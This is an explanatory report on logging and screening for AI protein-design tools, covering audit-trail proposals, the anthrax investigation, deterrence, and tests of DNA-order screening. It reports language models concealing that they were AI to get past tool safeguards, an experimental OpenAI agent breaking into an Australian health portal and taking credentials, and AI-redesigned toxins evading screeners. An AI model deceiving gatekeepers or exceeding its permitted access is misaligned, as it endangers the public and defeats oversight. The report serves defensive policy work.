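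The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposed a pilot project in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024). It then developed a standard, the Biodesign Metadata Exchange, with the software company Lattice Automation, and they published it in *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (August 2025). *Metadata* here means everything about a design except the sequence itself.

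Synthesis companies that screen orders compare them with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. A design unlike anything in nature may give an inconclusive result. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, a series of short articles, the company must either question the customer, which may be slow and costly, or fill the order without the full context. NTI wants to provide that context by sending the company the design's history.

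For each operation on a design, the software would record:

- what the operation was, under both the tool's own name for it and a general type such as "edit" or "transform";
- where it came in the order of operations, and at what time;
- which user was logged in;
- what changed in the design;
- which tool made the change and where the data came from.

The software could also attach a token showing that the sequence had passed a biosecurity check and another identifying the user, for example by ORCID, a permanent ID number for researchers. The proposal covers DNA editors such as Benchling and protein design tools such as Rosetta, but excludes simulation data and electronic laboratory notebooks.

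For Lindqvist, the process would look roughly like this:

1. She logs in to a design tool and edits one of her enzymes. After every operation, the tool adds the change to the record and updates the *checksum*, which is a hash of the design file.
2. When she exports the design, the tool also returns the record, encrypted or signed.
3. She sends the design to a synthesis company in the usual way.
4. If the company wants to know more, she sends the record. The company decrypts it, computes the checksum of the design and rejects the record if the two don't match.
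5. If they match, the company can reverse her changes one at a time, look at the earlier versions and decide whether to fill the order.

Unlike the operator's query log, this record would follow the enzyme she chose through later edits until she ordered it. But the company would see the history only if she placed an order and it asked for the record. If she never ordered a design, nobody else would have its record.

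#### Separate files and matching checksums

NTI keeps the record in a separate file from the design. This makes adoption easier because a tool can keep sending designs in its current format and add a second channel for the record. NTI also argues that it protects trade secrets, because the record could list the positions a user deleted, such as 10 to 20, but omit the letters. But the company can't restore an earlier version unless the record contains those letters. Developers would have to choose between keeping the customer's work secret and letting a reviewer replay it.

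Like the hashes in a query log, the checksums match only if every tool formats the sequence the same way. NTI suggests that the standard specify exactly what each tool must hash, such as the entire sequence in lowercase, and offers shared software libraries so that developers don't each write their own version.

#### Who holds the key

A checksum alone would not stop a dishonest user, who, as NTI acknowledges, could change the design outside the tool and then adjust the record to match. NTI proposes encrypting the record before the user receives it. The tool and the synthesis company could share a secret key, or the tool could sign the record with a private key and the company could check the signature with the public key.

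A signature reveals whether someone has altered a log file. Encryption hides the file's contents, but the type used in NTI's sample code (AES in cipher block chaining mode) does not by itself reveal changes. Signing also avoids giving every synthesis company a key that it, or a thief who broke into its computers, could use to create false records.

With either option, the tool needs a secret key, which an online tool can keep on the developer's servers. A desktop program runs on the user's own computer, where a skilled user may be able to extract the key or change the program. NTI sets this problem aside by assuming that the software which creates or reads the records "is not compromised". That may be good enough for a company that uses the history to sort honest but unusual orders, but it leaves out much of the difficulty of guarding against a determined attacker.

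NTI presents the exchange as a starting point for discussion. It proposes eleven measures for evaluating the system, including a test by people who try to defeat it, but reports no results from them. The claims in *Risky Business* that the standard saves time and reduces both false alarms and missed threats are therefore predictions. They also depend on what a reviewer can infer from a list of edits. The proposal gives examples of automatic rules, such as a minimum number of operations or a required order, but does not require every tool to apply the same ones.

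### RAND's cross-tool audit trail

In June 2026, RAND, an American policy research institute, published a proposal that would address some of these weaknesses, *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the same difficulty, that a synthesis company can't easily tell whether a customer designed a sequence for a safe or harmful purpose. It adds that ordinary documentation is easy to change and differs from tool to tool, so it gives neither the company nor a regulator a reliable chain of custody.

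Berke and colleagues' protocol combines a structured record of a design's origin and history with signatures from keys bound to particular hardware. It links records in hash chains and uses an append-only log that outsiders can check. The same rules would apply across design tools, including future ones. Berke and colleagues want the records to make work reproducible as well as tamper-evident, and to provide *nonrepudiation*, meaning that whoever signed a record can't credibly deny having signed it.

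Compared with NTI's exchange, the hardware key makes forgery harder for a user who controls her own computer, and the append-only log gives outsiders evidence to check beyond the tool developer's word. How much the key helps depends on which programs may use it. If any program on a laptop can get a signature from the chip, so can a modified design tool. Attestation could limit signing to approved versions, but then somebody would have to approve every update of every tool. Many academic tools are open source, and researchers routinely change them for good reasons.

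Berke and colleagues consider the technical components mature and proven in neighboring fields. In their view, three nontechnical obstacles matter more:

- no governance structure exists to operate the shared infrastructure;
- an audit requirement would burden some parts of the research community more than others;
- institutions have limited capacity to review the records and act on them.

The lack of an operator may be the hardest of these problems to solve with software. On the web, major browsers enforce Certificate Transparency by rejecting certificates that lack proof of logging. Synthesis companies could similarly refuse designs without an audit trail, but a company that did so alone might lose orders to competitors that didn't. Even if every signature worked perfectly, the burden of keeping records and the staff needed to read them would still raise questions of cost.

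Berke and colleagues therefore want policymakers to commission a process for designing the governance before anyone invests further in the technology. They ask groups of synthesis companies to try voluntary submission of audit trails, and regulators to work out what the protocol would mean for existing rules on *dual-use* research (work that could be used for good or harm). They also ask tool developers to review the specification early and identify what would be hard to integrate. Putting governance first makes sense, because engineers can't settle much of the design until somebody decides who may issue keys, read records and reject a tool.

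### What tamper evidence cannot show

A tamper-evident log protects an entry once it has been added, but it can't show that every query was logged. An operator could run a second copy of the model on a test server not connected to the log, and every hash and signature in the log would still be valid. Serial numbers don't help if the logging program assigns them, because a request that bypasses the program never gets a number. An auditor would still need an independent measure of usage, such as billing records or the amount of computing the model's servers did.

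A signature does not make a statement true. If Lindqvist falsely declares that she is working on laundry detergent, the operator can still hash the declaration, sign it and publish the tree head within the hour. The log would at least record what she claimed and when, so she could not replace the claim after an investigator contacted her.

The name in the entry is similarly uncertain, because it identifies only the account. The select agent rules forbid approved people to share the keycards and passwords that give them access. An operator could adopt the same rule and also require a fingerprint or a physical security key at login. These measures make it harder to use an account without the owner's help, but they don't prevent the owner from logging in and letting someone else use the account.

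The user may be an AI agent rather than a person. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards in biological design tools failed to stop AI agents from using them on behalf of non-experts, largely because several leading language models concealed or misrepresented the fact that they were AI. A valid signature from Lindqvist's key at 14:02 shows that someone or something was able to use her key at that moment.

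## What logs can prove after an incident, and whom they deter

The case for logging rests on two claims, that a log helps investigators find out who misused a model and that it deters people who know about it. Either claim can be true without the other. A secret log could identify a culprit but would deter nobody, and a warning that queries are logged might deter some people even if no log existed.

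The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters is a good test of the first claim, because investigators relied on the same kinds of records that the select agent rules now require.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes the evidence from a seven-year investigation and concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, mailed the letters alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment, so no jury weighed the evidence against him.

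Investigators started with the strain of the spores, Ames, which scientists have found in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The CDC had a list of laboratories registered to work with anthrax bacteria, but investigators couldn't be sure it was complete. They made their own list from interviews, published papers, records of transfers between laboratories since 1997, and inventories subpoenaed from more than 100 high-containment laboratories. They found that fifteen American laboratories and three foreign ones held Ames, which still left hundreds of people to investigate.

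#### The genetic match

When a technician grew spores from the letters, a small share of the colonies looked different from the rest. Scientists working for the FBI traced some of these differences to mutations and developed tests for four of those mutations. Meanwhile, the FBI collected 1,070 samples, which, according to the US Department of Justice, covered every Ames culture at every laboratory on the list.

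By early 2007, the tests had found all four mutations in only eight samples. Investigators could not tell from the tests where those samples came from, but they used the submission records to trace all eight to a single batch of spores called RMR-1029. Ivins had created the batch in October 1997 and kept it in a flask in his laboratory's cold room.

#### The flask's paperwork

Ivins kept a log sheet for the flask, with the date, recipient and quantity of each transfer. He made an arithmetic error of 100 milliliters and left out 14 withdrawals, which investigators found by comparing the sheet with laboratory notebooks and interviewing colleagues. In all, the sheet did not account for about 220 milliliters. He recorded one shipment, to a university in the Southwest, more than three years after he sent it.

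The missing volume proved little. The US Department of Justice believes the mailer grew the spores in the letters from material in the flask, and a culture can start from a very small sample. The National Research Council gave the same reason in 2009 for dropping vial counts. The sheet was more useful as a record of where the spores had gone, because investigators could use it to work out whom to interview.

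An early version of the flask's record placed it in a different building. Ivins later covered that location with correction fluid and replaced it with his own building, and his notebooks support the correction. Investigators still looked into everyone who had worked in the other building's containment rooms, up to 246 people, partly because of the altered entry.

Ivins, the main suspect, controlled the flask, wrote its log and prepared the samples from it that went to the FBI. The department calls some of those samples questionable. A dishonest administrator of a query log would be in much the same position.

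#### The door records

Entry records showed who could have reached the flask, but they began only in August 1998, ten months after Ivins created the batch. Investigators used notebooks, publications and lists of vaccinated staff to cover those months, and ended up with several groups of people who could have had access.

| Group | People with access |
|---|---|
| Containment rooms where the flask stood, September and October 2001 | 14, including Ivins |
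| The same rooms at any time since October 1997 | 131 |
| Containment rooms in the second building since October 1997 | 246, some of them also among the 131 |
| A commercial laboratory in the Midwest that received spores from the flask in 2001 | 42 |

The entry records also showed a change in Ivins's habits. From January to July 2001, he spent a total of 8 hours and 48 minutes in the containment rooms on evenings and weekends. He spent 31 hours and 28 minutes there in September alone, and 16 hours and 13 minutes in October. By December, this had fallen to about three hours. On each of the three nights before the first letters could have been mailed, he was alone in the rooms for more than two hours.

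Ivins told investigators that he went there to get away from a difficult home life. He also said he was avoiding a security guard who harassed him, but the entry records rarely showed that guard on his side of the building. His notes show that he checked on a colleague's mice on five of the later nights. The US Department of Justice accepts that this explains a short visit on each of those nights, but not the longer visits.

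None of these records shows what Ivins did inside. The department's inference depends on how long he stayed, how unusual that was and the lack of another explanation. Investigators need an exit time to calculate the length of a visit, but section 73.17 still does not require one. With only the records required by the federal minimum, they would have known that Ivins came in on three consecutive nights, but not that he stayed for over two hours each time.

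They also needed a long history, because they compared the autumn of 2001 with the two years before it and the year after. If the institute had deleted its entry records after 90 days, nobody could have shown that his September entries were unusual.

#### People the records cleared

Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same institute, became publicly known as a person of interest in August 2002. He had almost unrestricted access to the Ames strain until 1999. He had slides depicting an anthrax letter attack, and he had refilled a prescription for an anthrax antibiotic two days before each mailing. All of this looked damning but had an innocent explanation. People in biodefense commonly prepare such scenarios for training, and he was taking the antibiotic for a persistent sinus and bronchial infection.

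Investigators finally excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. To do this, they had to know which batch the spores came from and who could get into those rooms. Access records alone couldn't have cleared him while any Ames culture might have been the source, so he remained under suspicion for years while scientists developed the genetic tests.

The commercial laboratory's staff were easier to rule out. The laboratory kept its most useful records for accounting rather than security, billing every minute of work to a contract. These records showed that 37 of the 42 people had worked full shifts on both 17 and 18 September, so none of those 37 could have made the 16-hour round trip to the mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey. Investigators ruled out the other five on other grounds.

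#### What stayed disputed

The Justice Department called the genetic link to the flask conclusive. A National Research Council committee disagreed. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from, according to the accompanying press release, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*. The committee did agree that the spores were the Ames strain and that there was no evidence anyone had added silicon to make them a better weapon. KUNC's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case* (2011) covered the review as a criticism of the FBI. The FBI and the Justice Department issued a response, which the department lists among its *Amerithrax Documents*.

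Ivins belatedly logged the shipment to the southwestern university as coming from the flask, but it did not contain the mutations. The US Department of Justice suggests that he may have sent a different preparation, in which case the log was wrong. If he did not, material from the flask could lack the mutations.

The case against Ivins never rested on genetics alone, so the committee's finding does not clear him. But much of the remaining case was an argument by elimination, in which investigators ruled out everyone else who could have reached the flask. Such an argument is only as reliable as the list of people it starts from, and this list relied on entry records that began ten months late and a log sheet that omitted at least 14 withdrawals.

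### From flasks to queries

Suppose investigators recover an unusual protein after an attack, and a hosted model's log shows that 12 of its 10,000 accounts requested something similar. If the culprit certainly used this model, each of the 12 has on average a 1 in 12 chance of being the right account. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the culprit used it, the average falls to 1 in 24, and there is a 50 percent chance that the culprit isn't on the list. That is still much better than starting from 10,000 accounts. Investigators can then check the 12 against DNA orders, laboratory entry records and travel.

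An exact match with a logged output would be stronger evidence than similarity, but it would still identify only an account. The user could have emailed the file to a colleague, or a thief could have copied it, much as spores from Ivins's flask ended up in other laboratories.

Tracing a query to a user with certainty does not prove that the user did anything with the answer. To get from a design to an attack, someone must obtain the DNA, make the organism or toxin work, and release it. In the anthrax case, investigators had the spores used in the attacks and a claimed match to their source, and they still had to ask who had the skill, time and opportunity. A query comes much earlier in the process than a flask of spores, and as evidence it is closer to Hatfill's slides, which showed that he had thought about anthrax letters. Many biosecurity researchers would have equally alarming query logs.

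A query becomes stronger evidence when it contradicts something the user said. If Ana Lindqvist, the invented chemist, declared a detergent project and then spent a night requesting variants of a toxin, she would have to explain the discrepancy, as Ivins had to explain his evenings in the lab. The log would justify a closer look at her laboratory and DNA orders, though it would not show that she had made a toxin.

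A log can clear people only under stricter conditions. Lindqvist's harmless queries would exclude her only if investigators knew that the design came from this model, that the log was complete, and that she had no other account. The access records could help Hatfill because the FBI believed it had sampled every Ames culture at every laboratory that held the strain. Nobody can compile a similarly complete set of logs for biological models, because downloaded copies run without leaving a log. So a user may be able to show that she didn't request the design from one operator, but not that she didn't request it anywhere else.

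The anthrax investigators also tried something close to a query log search. They collected records of visits to web pages that listed contact details for the targeted news organizations and the Senate, covering the 90 days before 15 October 2001. The US Department of Justice counted 10.4 million records from 234,827 internet addresses. Investigators searched for any address that had viewed the contact pages on all the relevant sites before the postmark dates. The only two they found belonged to web crawlers, programs that build search engines and archives by visiting every page they can find.

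The search assumed that the mailer needed to look the addresses up online. According to the department, Ivins had written to NBC in 1987 at the same address that appeared on the 2001 letter to its news anchor. If he was the mailer, he may not have needed a website. A query log has the same limitation, since people query a model only for what they don't already know or can't do themselves. A novice may leave a long trail of basic questions, while an expert might ask for one design that looks like part of her normal work.

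### An incident that sat in the records for eight weeks

Investigators of the anthrax letters knew that a crime had occurred and searched for records of it. An operator may instead have a complete record of an incident that nobody knows about, as happened to OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal exercise. It broke into a statistics portal that belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

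- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally, after a retrospective review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for tips from the public.
- The agency's staff opened the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.
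- The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI thus took about eight weeks to find the incident in its own records and another four to tell the agency. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) explains that OpenAI began looking only because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, the June records might have stayed unread for much longer.

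The agency did not detect the intrusion itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a hearing in October, OpenAI agreed that the breach might never have come to light without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The company was then reviewing about 50 petabytes of records. OpenAI's records were therefore valuable, and probably the only way the breach could have been discovered, but they did nothing to limit it while it was happening.

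OpenAI's account of the records also changed. In its September email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). The statement that IT-Online relayed at the end of the month listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologized for the unauthorized access and for the company's handling of it. An investigator given only an operator's summary of a log should probably ask for the log itself.

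In biology, an eight-week delay could give a user enough time to receive DNA and start work. An unread log would still help investigators after an attack, but it wouldn't help anyone prevent one.

### When a log deters

Whether a log stops someone from misusing a model depends on what that person expects to happen. In the simplest version of the argument, a person refrains if

D × A × P > G

Here D is the chance that somebody detects the misuse, A is the chance that they attribute it to the right person, P is the penalty, and G is the expected gain, all as the potential misuser sees them. P and G have to be in the same units, so the formula is mainly useful for showing which factors matter. Because the factors on the left are multiplied, one near zero cancels the effect of the others. For example, doubling the prison sentence for misuse could achieve nothing if users believe that nobody reads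 the logs.

Logging should get credit only for what it adds to D. It adds little if a scientist already expects colleagues to notice anything strange in the laboratory, but it may add a lot if she works alone at a computer.

The table applies the formula to three people who each expect a gain of 10. The numbers are invented.

| Person | D | A | P | D × A × P | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
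| Insider using their own account | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 90 | Yes |
| Outsider using a stolen account | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 5 | No |
| Someone indifferent to punishment | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | No |

#### The insider

An insider is the easiest person to deter. The operator has checked her identity, her employer knows where to find her, and she could lose her career as well as her freedom. Even a 10 percent chance of being caught outweighs a modest gain, such as skipping an approval or satisfying her curiosity about a restricted topic.

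If the same insider values the result at 500 instead of 10, the log no longer deters her. If the Justice Department is right about Ivins, a door that recorded his entries did not deter him. As an authorized user, he may also have thought the risk small, because nobody had reason to question a scientist's late evenings in his own laboratory until the genetic evidence pointed to his flask. A legitimate user's work with a biological model would attract similarly little suspicion.

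An insider who controls the log can lower D directly by deleting entries. The hash chains and public tree heads described earlier partly deter this by making it more likely that an outsider will detect the deletion, but they do not make it more likely that anyone will read the entries.

#### The outsider with a stolen account

If someone steals Lindqvist's password, the log records his queries under her name. The operator may well notice the misuse, perhaps more easily than if she had done it herself, because the thief's working hours, location and interests will probably differ from hers. But the thief expects investigators to suspect her. Network addresses and device records might eventually lead to him, but he can try to hide those too.

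To deter the thief in the table, the operator would have to raise D above 0.2 or find a better way to attribute the requests. The operator could send account holders a summary of their own use at little cost. Lindqvist would notice 50 toxin variants that she never requested and could report them the same day, unless the thief had also taken over her email.

#### The person indifferent to punishment

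Some people expect to die in an attack, live beyond the reach of the courts or don't care what happens to them afterwards. The threat of punishment hardly deters them, however much is logged. They may still care whether the attack succeeds. If they believe that a reviewer will read the log in time to stop them, they expect to gain less from trying, and may give up or look for another route. This effect depends entirely on the speed of review, because a log that investigators open only after an attack doesn't deter these people.

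A penalty can't deter a software agent in the ordinary sense. It has to fall on the people who deploy the agent, and it will deter them only if they expect investigators to trace the agent's actions back to them.

### Warning emails in a hospital

Hospitals have long had a problem with employees who look up the medical records of neighbors, relatives or celebrities. Hospital software logs each time someone opens a record, which makes hospitals a good place to study whether monitoring changes behavior. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), a research letter in *JAMA Network Open*, reported a controlled trial at a large academic medical center.

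From January to July 2018, the center's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating. Of these, 219 received an email warning on the night of the access and 225 did not, according to the trial's registration text in Veeva's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*. Becker's Hospital Review's *How email warnings can stop snooping hospital employees* gives the results:

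| Group | Employees | Repeated the offense | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a warning | 219 | 4 | 2% |
| Received no warning | 225 | 90 | 40% |

The four repeat offenses in the warned group came 20 to 70 days after the first offense. The difference between the groups is one fewer repeat offender for roughly every three warnings, a very large effect for an email.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The registration text says that the 219 were "randomly selected", but the published title calls the trial nonrandomized. If someone chose whom to warn, the two groups may have differed from the start. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* lists the trial's sponsor as Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Protenus' *On the spot intervention 95% effective in reducing healthcare employees'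 unauthorized access* identifies one of the three authors, Nick Culbertson, as the company's chief executive and co-founder. Neither fact makes the result wrong, but an independent repeat would be worthwhile. Even a fair amount of bias would probably not account for the whole gap between 2 and 40 percent.

The unwarned group is at least as interesting for query logging, because the system logged and flagged these employees too, and 40 percent of them did it again. All 444 had already opened a record they shouldn't have in a hospital that logged such access, so the log alone had not stopped any of them. In terms of the formula, the email raised the employees' own estimate of D by telling them that their access had been detected. It did not change the penalty or the chance of attribution.

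The trial therefore compares a log plus a warning with a log alone. It can't show how much snooping there would have been without a log, or how many employees the log had deterred from starting. The people it followed were mostly acting on low-stakes temptation, presumably often curiosity. A small increase in D was enough because they had little to gain and could lose their jobs, whereas someone planning an attack has a much larger G.

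The trial suggests that operators of biological models should tell users about monitoring while they are using the model, not just once in the terms of service. Telling users that a person has reviewed their session from the night before might discourage careless or unauthorized use more than storing logs for another year. But if the notice quotes the suspicious request, a hostile user would learn which request to avoid next time, so the wording should be general. Dangerous use of a biological model is also much harder to recognize than a violation of the hospital's rule, which was fairly clear because the hospital knew which patients each employee was treating.

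### Moving to an unlogged model

A hospital employee who wants to see a particular patient's record can look in only one place, unless he asks a colleague to do it. Users of biological models often have an alternative, because many models are free to download. If logging only makes a user switch to one of these, it deters him from using the hosted model but not from causing harm.

The formula can be extended to cover this choice. Suppose a malicious user values a hosted model's help at 50 and a downloadable model's at 40, because the hosted model is better. Without logging, he puts the expected penalty at 5 for the hosted model and 1 for the downloadable one. The hosted model's net value to him is 45 and the downloadable one's is 39, so he uses the hosted model. If logging raises the hosted model's expected penalty to 20, its net value falls to 30 and he switches to the downloadable model.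 Logging has reduced the net value he gets by 6, from 45 to 39.

Once he has switched to a downloadable model, nothing the hosted model's operator does affects him. Even if the operator tripled its monitoring staff and the courts doubled the sentence, he would still have his 39 points. The effect of logging on such a user is therefore limited by how much better the hosted model is than the best one he can download and run. If the downloadable model were worth only 10 points to him, logging would leave him much worse off.

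The size of this gap depends on the user as well as the models. A novice may find a large model so hard to run that he gives up, or goes back to the logged model and takes the risk. A skilled biologist with a university computing cluster would hardly notice the difference. The people most capable of misusing a design are therefore also the most able to avoid the log by running a model themselves. GovAI's warning about programming agents suggests that this is becoming easier for novices too.

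Switching can still leave traces. A developer that releases weights only to named recipients has a register of who took them, a company that rents out computers has billing records, and a DNA synthesis company sees the order. Each of these gives investigators another lead, although none records what the user asked the model.

The hospital trial did not measure displacement, the example above is only an illustration, and the number of malicious users who would switch is unknown. Still, the possibility of switching affects which models are worth logging for deterrence. Full logging of a hosted structure predictor deters little misuse if anyone can download one that is nearly as good. It can deter more when applied to a high-risk design model whose weights the developer has never released, as long as nobody publishes an equivalent.

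## The difficulty of recognizing dangerous patterns of queries

Someone who uses a model to design a toxin still has to obtain the DNA and make the toxin in a laboratory. If a reviewer spotted the design in the log before then, the operator might have days or weeks to question the user, close the account or alert synthesis companies. An early warning could also stop people whom punishment doesn't deter.

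Monitoring query logs for misuse works only if dangerous use looks different from legitimate use, software can detect the difference, and reviewers can keep up with the alarms.

### Three signals

Monitoring software can examine the content of a session, the user's behavior over time, and whether the session fits the declared project.

#### Content

Software can assess content by similarity or by predicted function. A similarity search compares each sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. Function prediction estimates what a molecule would do, regardless of what its sequence resembles. For example, an operator could predict a newly designed protein's structure and check whether it resembles that of a known toxin.

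Similarity searches are the more mature method, but they produce many false alarms. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper on screening DNA orders, explains that screeners define dangerous sequences mainly by the organism they come from. Software may therefore flag a harmless gene from a regulated organism. The plague bacterium, for instance, has genes for processing sugar that do nothing to make it deadly. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that in a test of BLAST, the standard similarity search, an average of 34 percent of results wrongly indicated a resemblance to a pathogen or toxin sequence of concern.

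Similarity searches also miss hazards that resemble nothing in the database, and someone has to compile that database. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, governments don't organize their lists of dangerous agents by sequence, so an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has had to work on a shared sequence list.

#### Behavior over time

Software can also look for changes in how someone uses a model, such as a jump in the number of requests, unusual hours, a new subject or a growing number of flagged outputs. Legitimate research can produce similar changes, as when a scientist doesn't use a model for months and then runs it all weekend before a grant deadline. In the invented record of Ana Lindqvist, the only flag was for an unusually large number of designs, and the reviewer closed it the next day.

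A project split across sessions, accounts or providers is harder to see.

#### Mismatch with the declared project

The operator can compare what users do with what they said they would do. DNA synthesis companies already make a similar check. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that these companies consider who is ordering a sequence and why, as well as the sequence itself.

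This signal depends on how precise the declaration is. A declaration of "heat-stable lipase for laundry detergent" rules out most of biology, but "protein engineering" is so broad that it rules out almost nothing. Even a precise declaration goes out of date when a scientist follows up a surprising result or helps a colleague with a different project.

#### Why legitimate use can look dangerous

The content of queries will often look most suspicious when the users have good reasons to work on dangerous material. A scientist can't develop a vaccine against a virus, an antidote to a toxin or a diagnostic test for either without studying the proteins involved. Operators also have no agreed list of what should worry them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* observes that AI developers and policymakers have not set clear, consistently applied boundaries around the riskiest capabilities of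 biological models.

Operators also have hardly any real examples of misuse to learn from. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. This is good news, but it makes misuse detectors harder to build than spam filters, which developers can train on millions of real spam messages. Operators of a biological model can measure how often a rule flags legitimate users, but they have to invent malicious sessions to test whether it would catch them.

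### Microsoft's test of DNA-order screening

A team led by Microsoft researchers invented examples of dangerous DNA orders rather than dangerous model sessions. An operator that wanted to screen its model's outputs would probably start with the similarity-based software that DNA synthesis companies use.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in *Science*, began as a project in late 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software no longer recognized them.

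In the test, the team used AI to generate about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News. These had different amino acid sequences but were meant to keep the original shape and possibly the original function. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the researchers used OpenFold, a structure predictor, to estimate which ones might still work. They then submitted the sequences to four developers of screening software.

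#### Before and after the fix

DNA screening software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23 percent of the variants. The research team worked confidentially with the software developers and other partners for ten months, and most of the developers issued upgrades.

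Ticong gives an average detection rate of 72 percent for the upgraded software. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report an average of 97 percent, but only for the variants that computer measures rated more likely to keep their function. The lower figure presumably covers all the variants, including many that had probably stopped working. The 97 percent figure matters more for security because a toxin that doesn't work is harmless even if the software misses it.

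The researchers delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fixes. They also put the sensitive data under managed access, which relies on checking who wants the data and why. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, scientists must apply to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request.

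#### What a computer-only test leaves open

The team did not make any of the proteins. A structure predictor can be wrong, and a protein can fold into the right shape and still do nothing. The 97 percent is therefore a detection rate for designs that looked promising in computer predictions. The rate could be higher or lower for designs that would actually work as toxins.

Later laboratory work is mildly reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used harmless proteins in place of toxins. The results suggested that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and differ enough from natural ones to get past the upgraded software.

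Wittmann and colleagues also tested how short a piece of DNA the upgraded software could still recognize. Two of the four tools stayed accurate down to about 50 nucleotides (DNA letters), the length that a 2024 US government framework recommended tools handle by October 2026. The third missed many hazardous sequences, and the fourth wrongly flagged many harmless ones. Alternative versions from the developers of those last two tools did better.

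This test was easier than it sounds because, apart from the natural originals, it included only designs that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length. It therefore can't show how the tools would handle the designs they had missed.

Horvitz wants future screening to depend on "what the sequence does, not just how it looks". According to Wittmann and colleagues, no software of this kind is ready for operational use yet. They believe current AI tools mostly cannot design proteins different enough from natural ones for screeners to need such software, but they expect similarity searches to become less effective as the tools improve. For short or heavily altered sequences, they think screeners will probably need context, such as information about the customer and their other orders.

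An operator with a full-content log has some of that context, so the weakness of content screening is partly a reason to keep logs. That weakness also means the operator can't rely on a program that judges one sequence at a time.

### "Know Your Scientist"

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman et al., February 2026) goes further and would move the main check from the design to the person. It borrows from "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities and watch their transactions for signs of crime.

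#### How the three tiers work

The proposal has three tiers:

- **Institutional gatekeeping.** Researchers apply for access through their university, company, hospital or government laboratory, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the proposed use.
- **Output screening.** Software checks the model's outputs as it produces them, using similarity searches and databases of known functions. If it flags an output that the declared project doesn't explain, the operator can hold the output while a person reviews it.
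- **Behavioral monitoring.** Software looks at each user's activity over a longer period. Repeated flags, unexpected patterns of access or a drift away from the declared project add up until they cross a threshold and trigger a review.

The operator decides which institutions to trust and asks more of those that want access to riskier models. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research under established oversight, or a good compliance record. Unaffiliated researchers would need an institution to sponsor them and take responsibility for their use. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk.

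Operators would also refuse access to anyone who is on the government's sanctions, terrorism or export-control lists, or who has been convicted under biological weapons laws. Software may raise alarms, but only a person may suspend or revoke a user's access.

The scheme has universities check users, whereas Carter and Butchello's leaves this to the developer or hosting platform. A university is better placed to know whether a postdoctoral researcher exists and what she works on, but it can't see what she does with the model, so the operator has to monitor her use.

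#### The vaccine researcher and the mitochondria researcher

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the mismatch signal with two users who generate similar sequences. The first is developing influenza vaccines and generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the declared project, and the researcher continues. The second user says he analyzes the genomes of mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. When he generates similar sequences, the reviewer escalates the case because his declared project does not explain them.

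The examples show how a declared project can help when content alone can't. A similarity search would treat the two users identically, and blocking every viral sequence would stop the vaccine work. With the declared project on record, a reviewer can ask the second user why his query doesn't match it. The mismatch doesn't prove that he is dangerous, since he may have changed projects, uploaded the wrong file or helped a colleague.

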